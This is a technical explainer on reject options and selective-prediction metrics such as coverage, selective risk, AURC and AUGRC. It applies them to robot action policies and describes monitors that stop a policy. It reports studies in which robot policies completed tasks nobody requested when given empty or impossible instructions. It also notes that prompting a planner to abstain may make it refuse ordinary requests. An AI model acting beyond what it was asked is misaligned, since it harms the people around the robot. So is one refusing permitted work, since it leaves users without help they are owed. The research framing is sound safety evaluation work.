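# Selective prediction and reject-option metrics for robot action policies

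## What is a reject option, and why does a robot policy need one?

A reject option is a rule that lets a predictive system withhold its answer. An ordinary classifier that sorts photographs of machine parts into "sound" and "cracked" has to label every photograph, including the blurred ones. With a reject option, it can abstain, and a person inspects the part instead. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction. One component produces an answer. A second, the selection function, computes a confidence score for that answer and releases it only if the score reaches a threshold. A reject option makes sense wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

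The idea goes back to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. The 1970 paper derived the best rule for trading errors against rejections, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the problem as a trade-off between how often a system answers and how often its answers are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, and most current work on selective classification builds on their work.

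### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose the classifier receives 100 photographs. It labels 80 and abstains on 20, and 4 of its 80 labels are wrong. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the average loss over the cases it answers, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Every error here counts as a loss of one, but other applications weight some errors more heavily than others. The 20 abstentions lower the coverage but are not counted in the selective risk.

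Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write the same measures as counts. With C correct answers and E errors among N questions, coverage is (C + E)/N and selective risk is E/(C + E). A system that always abstains has zero coverage and undefined selective risk, because C + E is zero. Neither number means much without the other. A stricter threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots this relation. A better selection function can lower risk while raising coverage. On a set of trivia questions, Terven and colleagues replaced a filter based on a language model's own confidence with a selector they had trained for the purpose. Coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the selector still beat the filter but did worse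 than never answering under a score that penalises mistakes.

### What a vision-language-action policy puts out

A robot policy is a learned function that maps observations, and often an instruction, to robot actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction, usually with readings of the robot's own position, and outputs motor commands without any verbal reply.

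The policy issues commands in short batches called action chunks. In the experiments in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each action consists of seven numbers, six that move the arm and one that opens or closes the gripper, and each chunk contains eight actions. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the policy uses them to compute the next chunk. This cycle repeats until the robot succeeds, fails, runs out of time or stops. The whole attempt is called an episode, or rollout. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) limits episodes in a simulated kitchen to 300 steps. An episode of that length would take 38 chunks at eight actions each.

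Every possible output is a set of motor commands, and none of them means "I decline". The nearest thing to a refusal is a chunk that commands no motion, which can't be distinguished from a pause. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, and each demonstration, as Jang and colleagues point out, starts with a task instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task. Some data pipelines even delete the steps in which the robot stands still. The policy therefore never sees an example in which the right response is to stay still.

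Jang and colleagues gave six trained policies an empty instruction for 200 episodes each. They counted an episode as a "non-start" if the arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task. None of the 1,200 episodes was a non-start, and five of the six policies completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of their episodes. Two of the policies, both versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, also received instructions that no robot could follow, such as "eat the cream cheese". They held still in none of 400 episodes, and one completed a different task in 61% of its episodes and the other in 73%. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction did not stop any of the six policies.

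All of these results come from one simulated kitchen layout, so the percentages should not be generalized far beyond it, but the pattern has also appeared elsewhere. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robustness test for VLA policies, a policy went through the motion of grasping a bottle of salad dressing after the experimenters had removed it from the scene.

Some robot systems can decline an instruction. Hsieh and colleagues trained a VLA to detect false premises and offer a correction before acting (cited in Hou, Wu and Chang's *ConflictVLA-Bench*, 2026). Some robots also have a planner above the motor policy, a vision-language model that writes plans in words and can write a refusal instead. But these planners often fail to refuse when they should. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave such planners 6,069 instructions that called for abstention, and the best of them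 abstained on 39.0% without special prompting. In *VLN-NF* (2026), by contrast, a navigation agent with an added "not found" action could give up its search too early.

### Why an abstention needs a record

An unfinished task doesn't show that a robot abstained, because the policy may have attempted the task and failed. Hou and colleagues paired false-premise instructions with valid versions of the same tasks, then examined cases in which a policy completed the valid task but failed the invalid one. In many of these, the arm still approached the original object along much the same early path and only fumbled later, a pattern they call Failed Persistence. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for hazardous instructions, where a clumsy policy can look as safe as one that holds back for good reason.

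Coverage and selective risk depend on whether the robot stopped deliberately or tried and failed, and the same video footage can fit either explanation. Suppose the robot completes 60 of 100 episodes of permitted tasks and leaves 40 unfinished. If all 40 were deliberate stops, coverage is 60% and selective risk is zero. If all 40 were failed attempts, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%.

A robot's abstention therefore has to be a recorded decision not to carry out or continue a task. The policy can make this decision, or a monitor can, which is a separate component that watches the policy and can raise an alarm or stop it. Chen and colleagues tested a monitor that uses an external vision-language model to judge the scene at the start of the task and again roughly every 20 steps. The monitor either passes on the policy's action or replaces it with a command to hold.

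Jang and colleagues built a simpler one, a gate that acts once, at the start of an episode. It runs the policy twice on the first image, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one, and keeps the arm still if the two action chunks are nearly the same. With one GR00T policy, the gate let the robot act on 197 of 200 ordinary instructions, a coverage of 98.5%, and on only 1 of 200 requests to "do something". With another policy, π0.5, it blocked 22% of the ordinary instructions and let through 34% of the nonsense ones, so a gate that works with one policy needs to be tested again with the next.

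Coverage can be reported together with the risk among the covered cases. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that either executes or withholds a candidate action chunk. In simulation, the layer executed 80% of decisions, and 3.1% of those led to a safety violation, mostly excessive contact force. Without abstention, the violation rate was 8.6%.

### The bottle and the rack

Someone tells a robot arm in a kitchen to put a wine bottle on a rack, but the bottle should not go there, perhaps because the shelf has cracked. Liu and colleagues use this task in simulation and declare it prohibited without giving a reason; the cracked shelf is an example added here.

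The robot can stop before it moves, while reaching across the table for the bottle, while carrying it, or while releasing it onto the shelf. If it stops while reaching, the arm may already have nudged something. If it stops during release, the shelf is already taking some of the bottle's weight. Each of these stops is an abstention if the policy or a monitor records it. A stop after the robot has begun to move is also an abort.

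A robot's fallback is what it does after it stops a task. It can hold still, release the object or return the arm to its home pose. Liu and colleagues let an ordinary policy begin the bottle task and then handed control, partway through, to a policy they had trained to give up the task. One such policy, which had learned to return to the home pose, never placed the bottle. When it took over ten steps after the gripper first began to close, it caused no physical incidents. When it took over about halfway between that point and completion, 65% of the runs ended in an incident such as a drop. A second policy, which had learned to keep holding the bottle, caused no incidents at either moment. A score based on whether the bottle reached the rack would be the same for both policies.

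### Where the comparison with a classifier breaks down

The theory of the reject option was developed for classifiers and rests on three assumptions that don't hold in the bottle task: each input gives one decision, abstaining carries a fixed penalty, and abstaining leaves the world unchanged.

A classifier answers or abstains once per photograph, but a robot policy chooses a new action chunk dozens of times in an episode, and each image it receives depends on its earlier actions. A refusal at one moment is therefore poor evidence that the policy will refuse at the next. Liu and colleagues ran their home-returning policy on a second prohibited task, turning on a stove. When the policy started from the beginning, it never turned the stove on. When it took over early in an attempt already under way, it turned the stove on in 97.5% of runs, and when it took over midway, it did so in every run.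 The researchers created these handovers on purpose, and the policy might never reach such states on its own, but it would have passed a test that checked only its first decision.

Chow's formulation assigns a fixed penalty to each rejected case. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this penalty enters the loss function as a parameter. The scoring rule of Terven and colleagues likewise gives every abstention zero points. No single value fits the bottle example, because the harm from stopping depends on the moment, the state of the object and the fallback. If the robot stops before moving, the chore is left undone. A stop in mid-air also leaves someone to take the bottle out of the gripper, and with the wrong fallback the user may lose the bottle too. Holding still is not always the right fallback either. Liu and colleagues applied it only to tasks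 on which a scripted hold had first proved harmless, and they note that an unstable object may call for a controlled movement, such as setting it down.

The assumption that abstaining leaves the world unchanged does the most damage when it fails. After a classifier abstains, a person can take up the same photograph with nothing lost except time. A robot's user gets something comparable only when the robot stops before moving. After an abort, the person takes over a different situation, with the arm extended and the bottle in its grip or on the floor. The situation can also keep changing after the stop. When Liu and colleagues watched their holding policy for 440 steps instead of 220, on tasks that involved placing a bowl, the bowl's average displacement grew from 4.8 to 6.6 cm. The share of runs in which the prohibited placement happened anyway rose from 6.9% to 9.4%, all of it in one of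 the four tasks. A stop that comes as the gripper opens may also fall after the commit point, the last moment at which stopping still prevents the harm.

Selective risk doesn't measure any of this, because it excludes abstentions. If the robot aborts 20 of 100 bottle episodes in mid-air and drops the bottle in 13 of those 20, the 65% rate from the simulation, the selective risk over the other 80 episodes is the same as if it had set all 20 bottles down gently.

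## When should a classifier reject, and how is its rejecting scored?

Selective risk ignores abstentions, so by itself it doesn't determine how often a system should abstain. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) addresses this by seeking the decision rule with the lowest expected loss, after a designer assigns a loss to each outcome, including abstention. The paper studies machines that read printed characters, where poor printing or noise in the device can spoil the image. It also considers an alternative criterion, which fixes the share of characters the machine rejects and minimizes errors on the rest.

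### Chow's rule

A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, where c lies between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the rejection loss to the error loss matters, so if a wrong label costs a factory £50 and a manual inspection costs £10, c is 0.2.

Take one input, and call the probability of its most likely class p. If the classifier answers with that class, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. A rejection costs c whatever the true class turns out to be. Rejecting is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, or, rearranged, when

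p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. If p is exactly 1 − c, the two choices have the same expected loss. The rule also minimizes the average loss over a stream of inputs, because the decision on one input doesn't affect the next.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule for two classes with c = 0.2. In the earlier machine-parts example, the classifier would answer "cracked" if the probability of a crack is above 0.8, answer "sound" if it is below 0.2, and reject everything in between. The answer is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so the classifier only has to determine which side of each boundary an input falls on. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore avoid estimating probabilities. They train one classifier that answers "cracked" only above 0.8 and another that does so above 0.2, and reject when the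 two disagree.

They also assume that c, the loss from a rejection, is below 0.5. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so rejecting can't reduce the expected loss if c is 0.5 or more. With ten classes, the top probability can be as low as 0.1, so rejecting can reduce the expected loss even when c is above 0.5.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the optimal system's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose the system rejects inputs whose chance of error is above 20%, and the designer lowers the threshold slightly, so that the system rejects one more input in every hundred. The newly rejected inputs each have a chance of error close to 20%, so the error rate over all inputs falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Summing such steps gives the error rate at any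 threshold without labelled examples, provided that the probabilities are right.

### What the rule takes for granted

A classifier's estimated class probabilities are seldom right. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) give an example with two overlapping classes, where the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts inputs of the overestimated class that it should reject, and rejects inputs of the underestimated class that it should accept. Raising the threshold reduces the first mistake but increases the second. Using a separate threshold for each class, with a higher one for the overestimated class, can recover the correct decisions.

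Fumera and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each class on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England, classifying 5,820 test pixels into five kinds of ground cover. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20%, and a neural network gave similar results. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will nearly always fit a given set of pixels better than one, so the gain on new images is probably smaller.

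Probabilities can also be wrong because the input is unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as applying where the correct label is unclear, and novelty rejection where the classifier has seen little or no training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. A blurred photograph of a machine part should give probabilities near 50%, so the rule rejects it. A photograph of a banana may well give "sound" a probability of 99%, because the classifier has to divide its probability between two labels that don't apply.

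The rule also assumes that every error costs the same. Suppose passing a cracked part as sound costs 1, scrapping a sound part costs 0.1, and an inspection costs 0.05. A part with a 6% chance of a crack should be inspected, because passing it has an expected cost of 0.06. A part with a 60% chance of a crack should be scrapped, because that has an expected cost of only 0.04. So the classifier rejects an input when it is 94% sure of the label but answers when it is only 60% sure. The general form of Chow's rule handles this by comparing c with the expected cost of the best answer instead of with 1 − p.

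The penalty for rejection is harder to correct because it changes during a robot's episode. A robot that can wait one more step before deciding must also account for the penalty for waiting.

### Three ways to set the threshold

A designer may be unable to name c at all. The cost of a broken bottle and the cost of interrupting its owner have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways to state the problem:

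- Fixed rejection cost: minimise the average cost when each rejection costs c. With an error cost of 1, this average is the joint risk (the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly) plus c times the share it rejects.
- Bounded risk: set a maximum selective risk and answer as many inputs as possible within it.
- Bounded coverage: set a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible.

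Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the bounded-coverage problem, though Chow's 1957 alternative comes close, because fixing the rejection rate also fixes the coverage.

Suppose half of all inputs have a 2% chance of error, a quarter have an 8% chance, and the last quarter have a 30% chance. With a rejection cost of 0.1, the classifier answers the 2% and 8% groups and rejects the 30% group. Its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 4%. If the designer instead allows a selective risk of up to 5%, the classifier can also answer 12% of the hardest group, picked at random, which raises coverage to 78%. If the designer requires 80% coverage, the classifier has to answer 20% of the hardest group, and selective risk rises to about 5.6%.

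In each case the classifier answers the safest inputs first, and Franc and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a system answered a risky input and rejected a safer one, exchanging the two would lower its risk and leave its coverage unchanged. All three problems therefore have solutions of the same form, differing only in the threshold. The system answers when the expected loss on an input is below the threshold, rejects when it is above, and may have to choose at random when the two are equal. Charoenphakdee and colleagues remark that the bounded-risk solution need not be Chow's rule. This is compatible with the result, since the threshold no longer equals a given cost and the random choice may be necessary.

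In the bounded-risk example, the target average risk is 5%, but the threshold is 30%. The system may answer some inputs on which it has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the easy inputs bring the average down. For a hazardous task, a designer may want to limit the risk of each action as well as the average.

Because of this shared form, a confidence score only has to rank inputs from lowest to highest expected loss to solve the bounded-risk or bounded-coverage problem for any fixed classifier. It doesn't have to be a true probability. With a fixed rejection cost c, the designer must also know which score corresponds to an expected loss of c.

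The right order in which to reject inputs depends on the loss. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele et al., 2026) studies a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The system predicts 4,096 yes-or-no features of the molecule, then ranks candidate molecules by how well they match. Uncertainty about the features was a poor guide to whether the system would find the right molecule, and uncertainty about the ranking was a better one. When the system was scored on the features themselves, uncertainty about the features worked best. By the same reasoning, a monitor that measures a robot policy's uncertainty about its next motor command may be poor at predicting whether the bottle will break.

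### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

Researchers test a confidence score on a finite set of n labelled predictions. Sort these from the most to the least confident, and let L(k) be the total loss of the first k. If the system accepts only those k predictions, its coverage is k/n, and the two risks are

selective risk: R(k) = L(k)/k

joint risk: J(k) = L(k)/n, which equals R(k) × k/n.

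The risk-coverage curve plots R(k) against k/n. The area under it, AURC, is the integral of selective risk over coverage from 0 to 1. For a finite sample, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, give the usual estimate, which is a plain average over all n thresholds:

AURC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n)]/n.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions whose losses, from most to least confident, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

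| Predictions accepted (k) | Loss of the last one accepted | Selective risk R(k) | Joint risk J(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

The selective risks add up to 1.886, so AURC is about 0.189. The joint risks add up to 1.4, so their mean is 0.14.

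The table also gives the solutions to the three design problems. With a rejection cost of 0.2, accepting three predictions gives the lowest average cost, 0.14. With a rejection cost of 0.4, accepting six is best. A maximum selective risk of 0.2 also allows up to six. A minimum coverage of 50% requires only five, but the sixth prediction is correct, so accepting it lowers the risk from 0.200 to 0.167. All these choices depend on losses that nobody knows in advance. A threshold that meets a target on ten past predictions may miss it on the next ten, so a guarantee for new data needs a statistical margin.

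Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected selective risk if coverage were picked uniformly at random. A designer usually has a range of acceptable coverage in mind, however, and a good average over all values can hide a poor result within that range. In an experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a selection method that did best at coverages of 50% to 70% had a favourable area under its curve but did worse than its rivals at 80%. For this reason, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC. In the ten-prediction example, these risks are 0.250 and 0.333.

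AURC values from different papers are often not comparable because papers calculate them differently. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses the trapezoidal rule, which measures the area under straight lines joining the curve's points. For the ten predictions, this gives 0.169 between 10% and 100% coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also divides this area by the width of the interval, which gives 0.187. The differences shrink as the number of predictions grows, but robot experiments often have only a few dozen episodes per task. The formulas also assume that no two predictions have the same confidence, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) states explicitly. A monitor that outputs only "low", "medium" or "high" violates this assumption, which makes the order of predictions within each group arbitrary.

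Combining results from several models causes another problem. The Pap smear study trained its classifier five times on different parts of the data and rescaled the confidence scores separately each time. A confidence of 0.9 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.9 from another, so a single curve drawn from all the predictions can have a quite different area from the average area of the five classifiers' curves.

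AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy before it rejects anything. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports that Vazhentsev and colleagues have proposed rescaling AURC between its value for a random ranking and its value for a perfect one. In the example, a perfect ranking would put the four errors last and have an AURC of 0.113. A random ranking would average 0.4, the overall error rate. The actual value of 0.189 lies about 26% of the way from perfect to random.

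### The case for averaging joint risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average in the first place. It covers only accepted answers, which makes sense at one fixed threshold, for instance when a doctor tells a patient how reliable an accepted diagnosis is. An evaluation across all thresholds, they argue, should instead measure how often the system lets an error through among all the cases it receives, including those it might reject. That is the joint risk, which they call generalized risk. They propose the area under its curve, AUGRC, as a replacement for AURC:

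AUGRC = the integral of joint risk over coverage from 0 to 1.

The two averages weight confident errors differently. If the most confident of ten predictions is wrong, it adds 1 to the first selective risk, 1/2 to the second, and so on down to 1/10, for a total of 2.93. An error in last place adds only 1/10, so the error in first place counts 29 times as much in the average of selective risk. In the average of joint risk it counts ten times as much, because the system would accept it at ten times as many thresholds. In the ten-prediction example, the error in fourth place accounts for 58% of AURC and 50% of the mean joint risk.

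In AURC, the gap in weight between the most confident errors and those in the middle of the ranking widens with more data. Zhou and colleagues show that, in a very large population, AURC gives each error a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the top 0.1% has a weight of 6.9, ten times as large. In AUGRC the weight is G, so the second error counts only about twice as much as the first.

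This can make AURC prefer a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Suppose two systems each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. One makes two errors, in first and last place, and the other makes three, in fourth, fifth and sixth place. The two-error system has higher accuracy, at 80% against 70%. It also ranks its predictions better by the usual measure, the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct prediction has higher confidence, at 50% against 43%. But its AURC is 0.303, against 0.259 for the three-error system, and a lower AURC is supposed to be better. Mean joint risk favors the two-error system, at 0.11 against 0.18.

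Traub and colleagues found a case of this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They compared a classifier trained with an option to withhold its answer against one that estimates its uncertainty by running the same network many times with random parts switched off. The first was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the second had the better AURC. This was due to a few confident errors, out of 446 errors in all, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A handful of labelling mistakes can therefore decide a comparison based on AURC.

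They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by each of the two measures. The top three changed with the measure on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data, so chance does not explain the changes. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, but which one is right depends on what an evaluation across thresholds is for, and this comparison can't settle that.

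AUGRC also has a formula that separates accuracy from ranking. Write a for the accuracy and q for the share of correctly ordered pairs. For a loss of 0 or 1,

AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

In the ten-prediction example, a is 0.6 and q is 20/24, so AUGRC is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The plain average of 0.14 is higher because it adds up steps, while the formula uses the trapezoidal rule. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence, so it cannot exceed 0.5.

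AUGRC does not measure how far users can trust a decision that the system has accepted, which they often want to know. The layer that Singh and colleagues built for robot actions executed 80% of decisions, and 3.1% of those led to a safety violation, so its joint risk was about 2.5%. Someone standing next to the robot while it moves needs to know the 3.1%, which is the selective risk. Traub and colleagues keep selective risk for this purpose and recommend AUGRC only for comparing methods in general. Joint risk at a single threshold is also flawed because a system can always lower it by answering less often, down to zero if it never answers.

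AUGRC's lighter weight on confident errors can also be a drawback. If a robot will carry out only the tasks in which it is most confident, the errors near the top of the ranking are the ones that will cause harm, and AUGRC averages them with errors on tasks the robot would never attempt. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range of coverage, which seems preferable to either full average when that range is known. Also, in the formula above, two thirds of the total of 0.12 comes from the accuracy term, which would be the same even with a perfect ranking. An accurate classifier may therefore get a good AUGRC even if it is mediocre at deciding when to abstain.

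### Scoring the rejections themselves

Neither kind of risk measures whether the system rejected the right cases. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposes three measures for a system at a given threshold, two of which also count the rejections. Non-rejected accuracy is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, or one minus selective risk. Classification quality is the share of all cases in which the system accepted a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one. Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to correct predictions among the rejected cases, divided by the same ratio for the whole set. A value of 1 is no better than rejecting at random.

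If the classifier in the example accepts six predictions, five of them are correct, so non-rejected accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. It rejects three of the four errors, so classification quality is (5 + 3)/10, or 0.80. The rejected cases contain three errors and one correct prediction, a ratio of 3. The whole set contains four errors and six correct predictions, a ratio of 0.67. Rejection quality is the first ratio divided by the second, or 4.5.

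If it accepts eight predictions instead, it rejects only the last two, both of them errors. Rejection quality becomes infinite because the system has rejected no correct predictions, even though two of the eight it accepted are wrong. A system that rejects few predictions can therefore score perfectly on this measure and still accept half of its errors. Condessa and colleagues acknowledge this and show that non-rejected accuracy, classification quality and the rejection rate together are enough to reconstruct all four counts: correct and accepted, wrong and accepted, correct and rejected, wrong and rejected.

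Classification quality is 0.80 whether the classifier accepts six predictions or eight. Accepting six instead of eight rejects one error and one correct answer. Under Chow's costs, this saves 1 for the error and adds 2c for the two rejections, so it lowers the total cost only if c is below 0.5. Classification quality is the same for both choices, which is equivalent to setting the cost of a rejection at half the cost of an error. The formulas of Condessa and colleagues show that this holds in general. Anyone who picks the threshold with the highest classification quality has therefore adopted that rejection cost, perhaps without intending to.

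Two systems that use the same classifier can sometimes be ranked without knowing the rejection cost c, provided it is between 0 and 1. If both reject the same number of cases, the one that accepts more correct predictions is better. If both accept equally many errors, the one that rejects fewer cases is better, and if both accept equally many correct predictions, the one that rejects more is better. More generally, a system that accepts more correct predictions and fewer errors than the other is better. The ranking depends on c only when one system accepts more of both.

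### Systems that are trained to abstain

So far, a designer could move a threshold along the ranking given by the confidence score. Some systems have no such threshold. Condessa and colleagues discuss a method for classifying land cover in aerial images that treats rejection as an extra class and assigns it together with the others. Getting a different rejection rate requires running the whole computation again, and nobody can predict the new rate. Such a system has a single operating point, with one coverage and one selective risk, so it has no AURC.

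The same problem arises with language models that learn to answer "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why the usual scores can't compare them. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it also answers only 4.95% correctly, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

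Each of these scores implies a rejection cost, c. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, so c is 1. The joint risk, which is the rate of wrong answers, counts an abstention as correct, so c is 0. Some researchers subtract the joint risk from overall accuracy, which counts an abstention as half an error, so c is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing systems at matched coverage. They adjust the threshold of a confidence-based system until it answers the same share of questions as a model trained to abstain, then compare the two selective risks. They applied this comparison to TruthRL, a method that rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. On one set of trivia questions, a model trained with TruthRL answered 72.7% and had a selective risk of 16.2%. The original model, which abstained when several sampled answers agreed too little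 in meaning, had a selective risk of 22.1% at the same coverage.

The difference could arise because the trained model abstains on better-chosen questions or because it simply knows more answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

selective risk = (original error rate)/(coverage) − (net gain in correct answers) − (share abstained)/(coverage) × (share of abstentions that were justified).

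The net gain is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. An abstention is justified if the original model would have been wrong. In the ten-prediction example with six accepted, the net gain is zero because the classifier's answers don't change. Three of its four abstentions are justified, so the formula gives 0.4/0.6 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.75, or 0.167, the value in the table.

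Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were justified, compared with 84.6% for the original models with the agreement-based threshold and 59.5% with a weaker confidence score. Although TruthRL trains models to abstain, its advantage over the agreement-based threshold therefore came mostly from better answers, with a net gain of about 5 percentage points.

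Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards, using a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. At matched coverage, this method had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. On one of the three models, its risk was about 5 points lower, but on the other two it was slightly higher than TruthRL's. The evidence suggests that a good answerer with a separate threshold can match a model trained to abstain, but it doesn't show a consistent improvement.

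A confidence threshold keeps coverage adjustable, which training could not do. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains makes coverage only partly adjustable, because the threshold can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model declined to give.

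A comparison at matched coverage holds only at that coverage, since two curves can cross, and both systems must be tested on the same cases. Within those limits, the method also applies to robots. Each policy that Liu and colleagues trained to give up a prohibited task has a single operating point, whereas a monitor with an adjustable alarm has a curve. To compare them, one would tune the monitor until it lets the robot act as often as the trained policy does, then measure the harm in the cases where each acts.

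## What counts as one prediction when a robot acts for a whole episode?

Comparing two systems at matched coverage only makes sense if both measure coverage in the same unit. In one attempt at one instruction, a robot may execute 25 action chunks and 200 steps. Coverage can be a share of instructions, attempts, chunks, or steps.

Suppose a robot takes 200 steps, in chunks of eight, to put the wine bottle on the rack, and a monitor stops it at step 150, while it is carrying the bottle.

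| Unit | A covered case | An error | Coverage in the bottle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The system agrees to attempt the instruction | It should have declined | 1 |
| Episode | The attempt runs to its end without an abstention | The attempt fails or causes harm | 0 |
| Action chunk | The robot executes the chunk | The chunk causes a violation, such as excessive force | 0.72 or 0.76 |
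| Time step | The robot carries on at that step | The step causes a violation | About 0.75 |

The chunk has two possible values because the stop interrupts the 19th of 25 chunks, which may or may not count as executed.

Suppose the arm also knocked over a glass at step 100. If each episode counts as one prediction, the selective risk excludes this error because the episode ended in an abstention. If each step counts, this is one error in about 150 covered steps, a selective risk of 0.7%. If each instruction counts, the error has no effect because the selective risk depends only on whether the robot should have accepted the task.

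The step-level coverage also depends on 50 steps that never happened. Without the stop, the robot might have finished at step 180 or continued to step 300, so the denominator of 200 is a guess. If we count only the decisions the monitor made, coverage is 99.3%, because it let the robot continue 149 times and stopped it once. If 20 of 100 episodes end in such a stop, coverage is 80% by episode, 95% by planned step and 99.9% by decision made.

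### Accepting or declining an instruction

Yeke and colleagues measure abstention once per instruction. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 still images from five robotics datasets with eight kinds of instructions, including requests for an absent object, requests that fit several objects, and contradictory demands. A vision-language model lists the objects in each image, and fixed rules and sentence templates turn the list into instructions that a planner should decline. The planner receives the image and the instruction and replies in words, and a language model labels the reply "act" or "abstain". These labels matched human annotators' labels on 97.5% of 200 sampled replies.

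Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the six planners, abstaining on 39.0% of the instructions, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model intended for robots, abstained on 16.5%. On average, the planners declined 41.3% of requests for a missing object but only 2.6% of requests that fitted several objects, where they tended to pick one and proceed.

Every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so accepting any of them is an error. Selective risk is therefore 100% for any planner that accepts at least one instruction. Only coverage varies, and here it equals the joint risk, which is 61.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A planner that refused everything would get a perfect score, which makes the benchmark's most encouraging result hard to interpret. When Yeke and colleagues added an abstention policy and worked examples to the prompt, the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER rose from 18.2% to 93.6%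 on a subset of 1,000 instructions. The prompt may also make the planner refuse ordinary requests, but the benchmark contains none with which to check this.

The score also doesn't measure what the robot would physically do. The labelling rules count a planner as abstaining when it proposes to scan the area for a missing mug, even though the robot would have to move to do this. A written refusal protects people only if the motor policy below the planner follows it.

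### Predicting the outcome of an episode

A system that predicts whether an episode will succeed can predict once, before the robot moves, or keep revising its prediction. The router in *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) predicts once. It measures how far the policy's internal representation of the first image and the instruction lies from clusters of representations from earlier successes. A small network then maps this distance to one of three decisions: act, think or abstain. If the decision is "think", the policy's own vision-language model describes the scene, and the router adds the description to the instruction and measures the distance again. The robot then abstains unless the new decision is "act".

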